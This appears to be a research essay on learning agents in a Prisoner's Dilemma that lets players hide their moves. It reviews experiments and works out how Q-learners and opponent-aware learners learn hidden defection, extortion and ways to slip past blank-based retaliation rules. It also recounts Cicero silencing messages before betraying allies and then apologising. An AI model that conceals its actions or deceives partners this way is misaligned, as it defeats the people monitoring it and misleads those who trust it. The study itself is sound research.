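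Once B draws this conclusion, it retaliates after every blank, so q = 1. Hidden defection is then worth 14 − c at δ = 0.9, no more than open defection, and cooperation can again last if δ meets the original grim threshold of 0.5. The two players may still defect, because if both already expect defection, open moves give neither a reason to change.

People readily draw this kind of inference when the other person hides past conduct. *Voluntary versus mandatory information disclosure in the sequential prisoner's dilemma* (Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon, 2024) reports an experiment with 386 participants in which one player moved first and the other answered. In some treatments, the second mover could choose whether to show a record of past choices. When disclosure was voluntary, first movers cooperated 46% of the time if they saw the record and 19% if they did not. When only chance could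 withhold the record, the figures were 37% and 27%. So first movers reacted mainly to the decision to hide, even in the early rounds. Without random losses of information, both players cooperated in 24% of encounters under voluntary disclosure and 26% under mandatory disclosure, compared with 11% when nobody saw any record.

Still, disclosure in that experiment did not unravel completely. In the voluntary treatment without random losses, second movers who hid their records answered cooperation with cooperation 35% of the time, against 53% for all second movers, so a hidden record suggested defection but did not prove it. Participants also met new partners each round, so nobody could punish a particular person for hiding, and a record covered many past choices instead of one move.

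Other experiments found that the option to hide does more harm. In *Voluntary Disclosure of Information and Cooperation in Simultaneous-Move Economic Interactions*, Kamei found that disclosure strengthened cooperation only under certain conditions, and that a non-negligible share of people hid their past and behaved opportunistically. People who disclosed earned more than those who didn't if they were sure to be matched with others who disclosed. Kirchsteiger and colleagues suggest that records from simultaneous games are harder to interpret, because a past defection may have been a response to a partner's defection. If they are right, two players who stay together should have less trouble, since B knows its own move in every earlier round.

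### When blanks stay ambiguous

Unravelling can fail if showing a move carries a penalty. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, trace this explanation to models by Jovanovic and Verrecchia, in which a firm withholds news that isn't good enough to justify the expense of disclosing it. Suppose A loses s points whenever it shows a move but none for hiding it. Open cooperation is then worth 30 − 10s at δ = 0.9. If B retaliates against every blank, a hidden defection is worth 14, so A should still cooperate and show it if s is below 1.6. If B retaliates against only one blank in five, a hidden defection is worth 24.3, and the limit falls to about 0.57.

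A cost therefore doesn't rule out unravelling if the penalty for silence is large enough. Bertomeu and colleagues make the same point about firms, and reject the common claim that disclosure costs imply strategic silence. In practice, people may stop disclosing at a lower cost than the calculation suggests. In *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Kamei and Nesterov let participants report how their partners had acted. When reporting was free, most participants reported and cooperation succeeded, but a cost strongly discouraged reporting. However, these reports were about other people's moves and largely benefited strangers, whereas a player that pays to show its own cooperation protects itself.

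Innocent blanks also weaken the inference. Bertomeu and colleagues trace this second explanation to models by Dye and by Jung and Kwon, in which some firms have no information to disclose and others can pretend to be among them. A fault in the observation channel could have the same effect in the hidden-move game. Suppose 10% of A's open moves reach B as blanks. An honest A now risks retaliation, which makes cooperation worth less to it. B therefore has to be more suspicious to keep hidden defection unattractive. At δ = 0.9, the break-even q rises from 0.11 to about 0.14. At that q, honest cooperation is worth about 28 instead of 30.

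Exploration has a similar effect even if the channel is perfect. With the settings suggested earlier, exploration makes A hide cooperation in 2.5% of rounds and hide a defection in another 2.5%. If A otherwise cooperates openly, half of its blanks conceal defections. If A also chooses to hide a defection in a further 10% of rounds, that share rises to five in six. B may therefore have little reason to distrust a blank early in training but good reason later.

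B could wait for several blanks in a row before retaliating. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) analyzes such a rule for reviewers who secretly agree to bid for each other's papers. A reviewer who quietly stops bidding looks unlucky, because honest bids often fail too. The other partner ends the arrangement after k failures in a row, where k must be small enough to deter cheating and large enough to spare honest partners. The paper compares this with Green and Porter's model of cartels, whose members see only a noisy signal of one another's conduct.

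With the payoffs used here and free hiding, hiding a defection in every round is unprofitable if δ^k ≥ 0.5, so k can be as high as 6 at δ = 0.9. If one open move in ten goes missing at random, the chance that any given three moves in a row all go missing is only 0.1%. Although a rule with k = 3 therefore seems to meet both requirements, A can defeat it by repeatedly hiding two defections and then cooperating openly once, so that B never sees three blanks in a row. This pattern is harder to learn than constant hiding, and a policy that remembers only the previous round may be unable to produce it reliably.

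Even when showing a move is free and every blank is deliberate, B still has to learn what blanks mean. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, receivers knew from the rules that a blank was always the sender's choice, but many remained too trusting. Senders with a 4 or 5 reported their number more than 90% of the time, as the theory predicts, but those with a 2 did so only 44.5% of the time. After a blank, receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, whereas full unravelling would have led them to guess 1. Those who learned the true number after every round guessed 1.9 on average, and in the last fifteen of the 45 rounds they hardly overestimated at all. When participants kept the same role throughout and got no feedback, their mistakes did not decline by a statistically significant amount. Raising the stakes tenfold did not help receivers either.

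B is more like the receivers without feedback. During a game it never learns what a blank concealed, and afterwards it gets its payoffs without learning which blank mattered. Unlike the human receivers, it also starts without instructions on how the game works. While B is learning, A has a strong incentive to keep hiding. If its partner ignores blanks and hiding is free, hidden defection earns A 50 points a game at δ = 0.9, 20 more than cooperation.

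## Control runs: the partner's moves always visible, and never visible

Suppose two learners that can hide their moves end up cooperating in 10% of rounds. Hiding may not be the cause, because the same learners might have defected just as often if every move had been visible. Two control runs can settle this, one in which each player always sees its partner's moves and one in which it never sees them.

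If the always-visible pairs also cooperate in about 10% of rounds, the option to hide isn't the cause of the low cooperation. If they cooperate in 80%, the option has lowered cooperation, and the never-visible pairs help to explain how. If the never-visible pairs cooperate in about 10% of rounds too, missing information is enough to explain the drop. If they cooperate in 60%, missing information isn't enough, and the experimenter has to look at how the learners use the option to hide.

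Both controls should keep the four actions of the main experiment and change only what the program writes into the record. In the always-visible run, it writes C or D even if the player chose to hide, and in the never-visible run, it writes a blank for every move. The hiding cost applies in all the runs, so the payoffs stay the same. Removing the option to hide could itself change the outcome, because a Q-learner with two actions and visible moves has 10 table entries to learn instead of 40 and so gathers more experience of each.

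### Why independent learners tend to defect

With visible moves and δ = 0.9, cooperating is better than defecting against either grim or tit-for-tat. But in most pairs of independent learners, neither agent learns to play either strategy, and the payoff table alone explains why.

At the start of training, both policies are close to random. Suppose each player cooperates half the time, whatever happened before. Defecting earns A 2 more points if B cooperates and 1 more if B defects, an average gain of 1.5 points. B's next move doesn't depend on what A did, so A loses nothing later. Training therefore makes A defect more often after every record.

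Defecting would lower A's payoff in the next round if B were more likely to cooperate after A cooperated than after A defected. B's cooperation in that round is worth 3 points to A if A also cooperates and 4 if A defects, which averages 3.5, or 3.15 after discounting. For this loss to outweigh the 1.5 points A gains immediately by defecting, B's two probabilities would have to differ by about 48 percentage points. If B's policy started with two probabilities picked at random, the difference would be that large and in the right direction only about one time in seven.

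B's own learning then weakens its retaliation. B has the same payoffs as A, so it also learns to defect more often after every record. As both of its probabilities of cooperating fall towards zero, the difference between them disappears. B can punish A only by cooperating less, so it can no longer punish A once it always defects.

Timing adds to the problem. An agent gets the temptation gain in the round it defects, but loses from retaliation at least one round later. A Q-learner's estimates take many rounds to reflect that loss, and by then B may be playing differently.

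Learning is much easier when the partner's rule never changes. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues simulated a selfish learner against fixed strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −2. The learner quickly learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, and more slowly with win-stay, lose-shift. Against most other fixed strategies, the best reply is to defect every time.

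Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already found a similar contrast. All their Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had difficulty against another Q-learner. They attributed this difficulty to the partner, which kept adapting and had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. They also varied how much history the learners received, the type of memory (a lookup table or a recurrent neural network) and the exploration schedule. Learners with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best.

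In a much larger simulation, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*) started 100,000 pairs of selfish learners with random strategies that depended on the previous round. Each player tried small random changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its own payoff. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, about 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. Pairs that started out always defecting kept defecting.

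### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

An independent learner adjusts its policy to earn more against its partner's current policy. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a different method, LOLA, in which player A evaluates its policy against the one player B will have after B's next learning step.

Let θ_A and θ_B be the adjustable numbers in the two policies, and V_A and V_B the players' expected discounted payoffs. The symbol ∇_A stands for the rate of change as A's numbers change, and ∇_B for the same with B's. If B is an independent learner, its next step is η∇_B V_B, where η is the step size. A therefore tries to raise V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η∇_B V_B). Approximating this for a small step gives the update

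new θ_A = θ_A + α∇_A V_A + αη(∇_B V_A)ᵀ(∇_A∇_B V_B),

where α is A's own step size. Without the last term, this is the update of an independent learner. In that term, ∇_B V_A measures how much A benefits from a change in B's policy, and ∇_A∇_B V_B measures how A's policy affects the direction in which B learns.

The random players from before show why this can lead to tit-for-tat. Suppose A becomes 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate after B cooperates and 5 percentage points less likely after B defects. A still cooperates as often as before, so an independent learner gains nothing from the change. But B's incentive to cooperate rises by about 0.3 points (0.1 × 3.15). If A continues until the difference between the two probabilities exceeds 48 percentage points, B starts learning to cooperate more, and each additional cooperative move by B is worth 3 or 4 points to A. The last term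 in the update pushes A in this direction. At the limit, A always cooperates after B cooperates and always defects after B defects, which is tit-for-tat.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, which are the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1 with 2 subtracted from each. The discount factor was 0.96, and each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating. The table gives averages over 50 training runs. The cooperation rates are calculated from the payoffs, since the average payoff in this game equals −2 plus the share of cooperative moves.

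| Learners | How they computed the update | Average payoff per round | Implied cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two independent | Exact | −1.98 | 2% |
| Two LOLA | Exact | −1.06 | 94% |
| Two independent | Estimated from sampled games | −1.98 | 2% |
| Two LOLA | Estimated from sampled games | −1.17 | 83% |

With exact updates, the LOLA learners scored 81% on the paper's measure of tit-for-tat play and the independent learners scored 21%. The independent learners' average payoff was −1.98, which is far too low for the 21% to mean that a fifth of the pairs were cooperating through tit-for-tat.

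A player also has a reason to switch to LOLA even if its partner doesn't. In a separate comparison, a LOLA learner earned −1.28 against an independent learner, which earned −1.54. Two independent learners earned −1.99 each.

In this form, LOLA needs access to the partner's policy. In the hidden-move game, this would give A information it shouldn't have, because B's policy includes its probability of hiding a defection. A could then take hidden defections into account without observing any. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the partner's policy from its past moves, using the Coin Game, where picking up a coin of the partner's color costs the partner points. Learners with access to the policy took coins of their own color about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those that had to estimate it. The estimate would probably be worse in the hidden-move game,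 since the moves missing from the data would be the ones B chose to hide.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Meulemans and colleagues later proposed an explanation for why LOLA learners cooperate. In their account, a player that anticipates its partner's learning develops an extortion strategy against an independent learner, making cooperation the partner's most profitable choice while keeping the larger share of the gains. When two such players then train against each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more.

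In 32 runs, groups that combined independent and learning-aware players came to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware players stayed in mutual defection. Playing against independent learners gave the learning-aware players a reason to stop always defecting, and playing against each other gave them a reason to stop extorting. LOLA combines both incentives because it models its partner as an independent learner that starts from the partner's actual policy. If it simulates too many learning steps ahead, the modeled partner no longer resembles the real one, and the players try to extort each other and both earn little.

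Meulemans and colleagues' method gives the learning agent's policy a record of several consecutive games, so it can detect how the partner is changing without reading the partner's policy. The method suits an experiment on hiding better than LOLA does, as long as the record contains the blanks and leaves out the payoffs.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that ordinary independent learners could cooperate without any of this machinery. They trained neural networks that take in the whole history of a 100-round game. Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner it had. Two learning algorithms both led to cooperation, with ten runs per condition. The learners ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed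 the fixed strategies, and also when they kept the mix but told each learner who its partner was.

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages. A learner trained only against the fixed strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They froze this learner and trained a new one against it, and the new one learned extortion. When two such extorters were trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. Without varied partners, or with a label that identifies them, a learner has no need to adapt within the game, so its partner has no adaptation to exploit and the process doesn't start.

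Whether independent learners tend to defect therefore depends on how they train, and an always-visible control could use this method to get cooperation. For the hidden-move game, the designer would have to remove the networks' past rewards from their inputs, because these would reveal hidden moves, and give the fixed strategies responses to blanks. If all of those strategies ignored blanks, the learners would learn that hiding a defection is safe.

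### Choosing payoffs that leave room for a fall

Simple Q-learners can also cooperate without varied partners. According to the 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues, pairs reach high levels of cooperation when they learn slowly and give future rewards a lot of weight. They maintain it with win-stay, lose-shift. The study behind this result used payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, with random exploration in 1% of choices.

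Those payoffs favor cooperation much more than the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used here. Rescaled so that R is 1 and P is 0, the payoffs used here become 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, so their temptation gain is five times as large. As noted earlier, they also rule out win-stay, lose-shift. An always-visible control run with these payoffs may therefore end in defection, in which case hiding moves could not reduce cooperation any further.

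One remedy is to lower T from 5 to 4. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift then have no reason to defect if δ is above 0.5. Hiding also becomes less attractive, because the temptation gain falls to 1 point. At δ = 0.9 with no penalty for hiding, a hidden defection beats cooperation against a grim partner only if the partner retaliates after fewer than about 6% of blanks, compared with 11% when T is 5. An experimenter should run the always-visible control first and adjust the payoffs or the training until the learners cooperate.

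### When players never see their partner's moves

If every move is hidden, no player can retaliate against a particular defection. Defecting earns 1 or 2 more points per round and has no effect on the partner's record, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Anticipating the partner's learning doesn't help, because LOLA works by making A's cooperation depend on B's moves. If A sees only blanks, it can adjust only its overall rate of cooperation, p. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, B gains 1 + p points by defecting, so cooperating more would strengthen B's incentive to defect. LOLA's extra term therefore pushes A towards defection. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, the term has no effect, since B gains exactly 1 point by defecting whatever A does.

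Learners don't always end up at the equilibrium, though. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, studied Q-learners that remember nothing about previous rounds. Earlier experiments with such learners had ended in defection. Waltman and Kaymak proved that they can settle on mutual cooperation if

R − P > 2(P − S).

The proof assumes that each player values a move at the last payoff it got from that move and almost never explores. It also assumes Boltzmann exploration, in which the worse a move looks, the less likely a player is to try it. Under these assumptions, a single exploratory defection ends mutual cooperation. The other player gets S for cooperating and starts to defect, and within a few rounds both prefer defection. To escape mutual defection, both players must try cooperation in the same round, because a player that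 tries it alone gets only S. The left side of the condition is how much worse defection looks during mutual cooperation, and the right side is twice how much worse cooperation looks during mutual defection, because both players must try it.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides of the theorem's condition equal 2, so the theorem doesn't settle which outcome occurs. Lowering T to 4 makes no difference, because T isn't in the condition. But in the version of the game set out earlier, the agents explore at a fixed rate, however bad a move looks. One exploratory move is then always more likely than two at once, so the same reasoning favors defection.

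The outcome can also depend on whether players remember their own moves. Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, gave pairs of Q-learners one piece of information about the previous round. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 0.01. The payoffs were 1 + b, 1, 0 and −b, so a larger b makes cooperation harder.

| What the two players saw | Result |
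| --- | --- |
| Each saw only its partner's last move | Unstable cooperation when b was small, defection when it was larger |
| Each saw only its own last move | Stable cooperation up to b ≈ 0.22, either outcome up to about 0.32, then defection |
| One saw its partner's last move, the other its own | Similar limits, but with switches between cooperation and defection |

At b = 0.2, players that saw only their partner's moves did not cooperate at any tested combination of learning rate and discount factor. In the other two conditions, cooperation reached about 80% when learning was slow and the discount factor was high. These figures are averages over 100 runs, each measured after 200 million rounds.

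Players did better when they couldn't see each other's moves, which seems odd. Zheng and colleagues argue that a player who sees only its partner's last move can't change its own next state by changing its move. Gains from occasional defections accumulate until one player starts exploiting the other, and eventually both defect. If the state is the player's own last move, defecting directly changes that state, and what happens in the new state affects how the player values the defection.

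The description of the never-visible control must therefore also specify whether each player sees its own move. In the record proposed earlier, a player that hides also sees a blank for its own move, so a never-visible pair always sees two blanks. If the record included each player's own move, the control would match the condition in which cooperation survived at low b. That experiment found only defection at b = 0.5, which corresponds to the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 have an even larger temptation gain. Defection is therefore more likely with either record, but this is inferred from an experiment with different payoffs.

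### Partial information in larger groups

Other experiments limit what learners know about each other in groups where players can also choose their partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues simulated 30 agents with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent used a neural network to choose a partner and a small Q-table to choose its move. The Q-table's state was the last move the agent had on record for that partner.

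When agents could record only moves made in their own games, mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when both agents in a pair updated their partner choices after a game, rather than only the agent that had chosen its partner. Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game. In 20 simulations, more than 90% of games eventually ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents, about 85% did, and adding a second observer raised this above 90%.

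They also varied how often agents could use information about everyone's latest moves. Using it 30% of the time was enough for about 85% mutual cooperation, so a group may not need full visibility. But the program set those times at random. If defectors could choose which games others saw, the visible 30% would contain few defections and be much less useful.

The low figures without observers are weak evidence about a pair of agents that never see each other's moves, because the agents in those runs did see what each partner had done to them. They lacked only information about how the partner had treated others, and there is no such information when the same two agents always play together.

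*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) tests whether it helps agents to know who their partner is. Groups of 32 deep Q-learners, which use neural networks in place of Q-tables, chose partners and saw each partner's last 1, 5 or 10 moves. In half of the conditions they also saw the partner's identity number. Each condition had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds. With one move visible, adding the identity number brought mutual cooperation below 30%, significantly lower than in any other condition. With 5 or 10 moves visible, mutual cooperation in the runs with identity numbers was above 50% and not clearly different from the runs without them.

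Son and colleagues explain the drop in cooperation by how much each type of agent has to learn. A defector only needs to recognize one agent it can exploit. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately to retaliate against each defector among them. This can't happen in a fixed pair, but Weis and colleagues also lost cooperation when they identified partners, for a different reason. Experimenters who train learners against several partners should therefore give them the same information about identity in every run. Otherwise, differences in that information might cause differences in cooperation.

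Son and colleagues also placed the agents on networks, 100 of each of three types, and matched them at random with their neighbors. Mutual defection was more common in networks where agents had more neighbors, and in networks where fewer links separated any two agents. An agent with many neighbors often meets a different partner next time, so someone else receives the retaliation, which works like a lower discount factor. A pair that always plays together doesn't have this problem, so the high defection rates in dense networks are a poor guide to how a visible pair would behave.

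### What the controls predict when learners can choose

The two controls have four possible combined outcomes, and each leads to a different prediction for learners that choose whether to hide their moves. These predictions are inferences from the payoffs and the experiments above.

| Always visible | Never visible | What to expect when learners can choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defection | Defection | Hiding can't lower cooperation much. Learners have no retaliation to avoid, so a positive hiding cost should nearly eliminate hidden moves. |
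| Cooperation | Defection | The result depends on blanks. If partners retaliate after them, cooperation should stay near the always-visible level. If they don't, it should fall towards the never-visible level. |
| Cooperation | Cooperation | Missing information alone doesn't end cooperation. If cooperation still falls, a likely reason is that one player hides while the other remains visible. |
| Defection | Cooperation | Hiding might even raise cooperation, since visible moves did not help these learners. |

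The second case is the most useful for studying concealment, because the results of the two controls are far apart and the main experiment's result can fall anywhere between them. In the first case, if hiding is free, open and hidden defection earn the same, so frequent hidden moves would not be evidence of concealment.

When agents can choose whether to hide their moves, the cooperation rate can also fall outside the range between the controls. Both controls treat the players alike, but with a choice, A can hide while B stays visible. As calculated earlier, if A would retaliate against B's visible defections, B may do better to keep cooperating even when A defects in more than half of all rounds. If B always cooperates and A defects half of the time, their average cooperation rate is 75%, which looks good, but A earns 4 points a round and B earns 1.5. The program should therefore report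 cooperation and payoffs for each player separately, in both the controls and the main experiment.

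## Training two learners that can both hide their moves

No published experiment appears to have tested two learners that can both hide past moves. The closest results come from learners that choose whether to announce a move in advance. Predictions about such a pair that can hide past moves are therefore based on the payoffs and the learning rule. The figures below are calculations, not measurements, unless a source is given.

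### Learners that choose whether to announce a move

In the announcement experiments of Sen and colleagues, a move stays hidden unless the learner chooses to reveal it, which is the reverse of the hidden-move game. In one of their games, each player has three actions. Both get 10 points if both choose action 1, and 5 points if both choose action 3, which is the only equilibrium. If A announces action 1, B can get 11 by choosing action 3, which leaves A with 4. If B announces action 1, A's best reply is also action 1. Over 1,000 rounds, A learned to conceal its move and B learned to announce. When both could announce in any round, most runs ended with 10 points each, compared with 5 for learners that could not announce.

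In the Prisoner's Dilemma, those learners came to hide their moves. The learners in Airiau and Sen's later experiment, which used payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, defected with or without an announcement.

These payoffs suggest why concealment could help early in training and matter less later. A player that announces its move gets 1 point for cooperating and 2 for defecting, because the partner defects in both cases. Defecting without an announcement gives 2 + 2p points, where p is the chance that the partner cooperates. Early on, when p is near 0.5, concealed defection earns about 3 points and is the best choice. As both players learn to defect, p falls and the advantage over announced defection disappears.

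Retaliation plays no part in this because the learners estimated only the payoff of the current round, and so acted like players with δ = 0.

Airiau and Sen repeated the test in *Learning to Commit in Repeated Games* with WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each move and learns faster when it is losing. In 40 runs of 10,000 rounds, the option to announce a move still did not produce mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They attribute this to the partner's short-sighted best reply. They also point out that if both players announced cooperation every round and a coin toss decided whose announcement counted, each would average 2.5 points, more than the 2 from mutual defection. Under their payoff table, this could not last because a player that stopped announcing would get 4 points every round.

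Airiau and Sen tested 57 two-action games, and players learned not to announce their moves in three games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. In those three, the only equilibrium requires players to randomize, so a player that announces its move loses the benefit of being unpredictable.

In other related work, someone other than the learner controls what the partner sees. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a third party supplies the information to Q-learning sellers. In simulations by Turrini, agents know nothing about a new partner in the first round but observe its moves afterwards, and cooperation can still emerge.

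Cicero, Meta AI's agent for the board game Diplomacy, comes closer to hiding by choice. Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, on how it did this. Cicero generated messages that were honest about its plans, and a filter then removed any that would hurt its position. When Cicero was about to betray an ally, the filter removed every message, so the ally heard nothing. In the next phase, Cicero often apologized for not having seen the ally's message in time, and people usually accepted this the first time. The attack was visible, though, and Cicero's silence came from a filter that its designers had built.

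### How one learner comes to hide

Suppose that only A learns. B plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until it sees A defect and then defects forever, but it ignores the blanks it sees when A hides a move. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, A gets a discounted total of 30 points by cooperating openly in every round, 14 by defecting openly, and 50 − 10c by hiding its defections, where c is the number of points A loses each time it hides a move. If c is 0.1, hidden defection gives A 49 points.

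The table shows how a Q-learner's estimates approach their final values. All estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. In each batch of games, A tries each action once while B is still cooperating, and defects openly once after B has stopped cooperating. Each update uses the estimates from the end of the previous batch.

| Batches | Open cooperation | Open defection | Hidden defection |
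| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 3.45 | 3.56 | 4.69 |
| 11 | 3.83 | 3.79 | 5.13 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 7.9 | 19.4 |
| 200 | 40.5 | 12.7 | 42.4 |
| Final value | 47.1 | 14 | 49 |

After one batch, each estimate is a tenth of the immediate payoff, so A has learned only about temptation and open defection leads. In the second batch, the consequences begin to count. A's estimate for the rounds after an open defection is 0.10, while its estimate for a round in which B is still cooperating is 0.50. The new estimates are

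open defection: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 0.10) = 0.96

hidden defection: 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × (4.9 + 0.9 × 0.50) = 0.98.

Hidden defection now leads, although its immediate payoff is 0.1 points lower. Open cooperation does not overtake open defection until batch 11, so A can learn to prefer hiding before retaliation makes open defection look worse than open cooperation.

The final Q-value of open cooperation is 47.1. A Q-value is calculated assuming the best known play from the next round on, so this is the value of cooperating openly for one round and then always defecting in hiding, or 3 + 0.9 × 49. Hidden defection has a Q-value of 49, so it leads by only 1.9 points, which is the temptation gain minus the hiding cost. Always defecting in hiding is worth 19 points more than always cooperating openly, which is worth 30.

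A lead that small can disappear when games end at random. The last round of a game has no next round to add to the update, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a hidden defection in that round lowers the estimate for hidden defection from 49 to 0.9 × 49 + 0.1 × 4.9 = 44.6. Open cooperation then has the higher estimate, and A cooperates until another ending lowers that estimate too. A could switch between the two indefinitely. With a learning rate of 0.01, an ending lowers the estimate for hidden defection by only 0.44 points, so it makes sense to reduce the learning rate late in training.

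A real learner also doesn't try its actions equally often. Suppose A has settled on open cooperation, which it values at 30, and its estimate for hidden defection is still zero. Each try moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards 4.9 + 0.9 × 30 = 31.9, so the estimate passes 30 after 27 tries. If A explores in 10% of rounds, it tries hidden defection about once in 40 rounds, so 27 tries take roughly 1,080 rounds, or 108 games of average length.

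If exploration stops sooner, A may never learn to hide. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes the same problem in Q-learning firms, whose prices stay fixed once they stop experimenting. It cites a 1974 model by Rothschild in which a seller revises its estimate of a price's profit only by charging that price, so it may settle on one that isn't the most profitable. Two learners that stop exploring after 500 rounds could look like dependable cooperators only because neither had tried hiding often enough to learn it.

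Policy-gradient learners may learn in a different order. Suppose A usually cooperates openly and its training compares total payoffs across games. One open defection lowers A's expected total by 16 points, and one hidden defection raises it by 1.9. Random game lengths alone give the total a standard deviation of about 28 points. The average effect would therefore reach two standard errors after about 13 open defections, but only after about 900 hidden ones. A would probably learn about retaliation long before it learned to hide. Comparing only games of equal length would remove most of this noise.

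### When the partner learns too

Suppose that A hides a defection in every round while B, also a Q-learner, still cooperates openly. B then earns nothing. It can respond by defecting openly after blanks or by hiding defections of its own, and the two responses affect A very differently.

Take open defection first. While B keeps cooperating after blanks and earning 0, its estimate for doing so falls by 1% each round. If it starts at 30 and B values open defection at 14, B starts retaliating after about 76 rounds. Suppose A has learned from earlier punishments that a defecting partner leaves it with a total of 10. The first time B retaliates against a hidden defection, A's estimate for hiding falls to

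0.9 × 49 + 0.1 × (4.9 + 0.9 × 10) = 45.5.

That is below the 47.1 for open cooperation, so A cooperates openly again. Cooperating after mutual open cooperation has never gone badly for B, so the pair can recover. B's estimate for cooperating in the first round has also been falling, but more slowly, because B revises it only once per game. If A keeps trying to hide for many more games, B will start defecting in the first round and the pair will no longer be able to recover.

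If B hides its defections instead, A's payoff from a hidden defection drops from 4.9 to 0.9, but A sees only blanks. Assuming that A values the record with two blanks as highly as it did before, one update gives

hidden defection: 0.9 × 49 + 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9 × 49) = 48.6

open cooperation: 0.9 × 47.1 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 49) = 46.8.

Both estimates fall slowly, but the one for hidden defection stays higher, so A has no reason to go back to cooperating and the pair drifts into mutual defection. Retaliation can teach A to stop hiding only if it is open, because nothing in the record connects secret retaliation to what A did.

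B has a reason to hide only while A still cooperates some of the time. Suppose A defects in a fraction f of rounds, ignores blanks, and answers an open defection with permanent defection. Always defecting in secret is worth 50 − 40f − 10c to B, and defecting openly is worth 14 − 4f. Hiding is better if

c < 3.6(1 − f).

If A already defects in every round, the right side is zero and B does better to defect openly. So both learners can gain from hiding only if each discovers it before the other stops cooperating. Occasional cooperation from A's exploration doesn't count, because A would make those moves whatever B did.

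Chance affects which response B learns first. With the settings above, a learner needs about 1,080 rounds to gather its 27 hidden defections, with a standard deviation of about 200 rounds. Two identical learners can easily reach that point 200 or so rounds apart, which gives the slower one time to learn open retaliation. If they reach it at almost the same time, both will probably hide. Runs with different random seeds may therefore end very differently, so the average over all runs could differ from the result of every individual run.

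### Where the pair can end up

Usui and Ueda test whether a rule is the best reply to itself after every possible previous round. In the hidden-move game, this test separates outcomes that can last from ones that learning should undo.

| Outcome | Points per round | Can either player gain by changing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate openly and answer a blank with permanent defection | 3 each | No, if δ is at least 0.5 |
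| Both cooperate openly and ignore blanks | 3 each | Yes, by hiding defections if c is below 2 |
| One hides its defections, the other cooperates | 5 − c and 0 | Yes, the cooperator gains by defecting |
| Both defect openly | 1 each | No |
| Both defect and hide it | 1 − c each | Only if hiding has a cost |

Stable and unstable pairs can thus earn the same payoff of 3 points. We can distinguish them only by their response to blanks, which is recorded in the saved Q-tables.

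Exploration makes the stable kind of cooperation hard to sustain during training. With a 10% exploration rate, each player accidentally departs from open cooperation in 7.5% of rounds. If both players respond to any such departure with permanent defection, a game that lasts ten rounds on average has only about 4.3 rounds before that defection begins. Measured cooperation would therefore be low during training even if both policies had learned what they needed, so it should be measured again with exploration switched off.

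One-sided hiding could last longer if A is an opponent-aware learner. Suppose A makes hidden defections in some fraction of rounds, chosen at random, and retaliates permanently against both B's open defections and B's blanks. B then does best to cooperate as long as that fraction is below about 0.62. An independent learner would go past this limit, since hiding more defections always raises its payoff against B's current policy. A learner that anticipates B's response has a reason to stay just below the limit, where A earns about 4.2 points a round and B about 1.2. This would be a form of extortion, which opponent-aware learners have found when moves are visible. Dharna and colleagues write that M-FOS, a 2022 method that influences a partner's learning without explicitly modeling the partner, arrived at extortion strategies without prior knowledge of them.

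*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows that learning agents with limited memory can reach a wide range of outcomes in repeated games, under different forms of monitoring, so theory does not predict a single end state. A pair may not settle at all, because nothing guarantees that Q-learning converges when every player is learning, as *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* points out.

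Results for visible moves do identify some of the settings that matter:

- **Learning rate.** Dolgopolov proved that a class of algorithms that generalizes Q-learning always converges to one of two states in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether players learn to cooperate or defect depends on the relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs. The formula may not carry over to a game with four actions, but a change in learning rate could still be mistaken for an effect of hiding.
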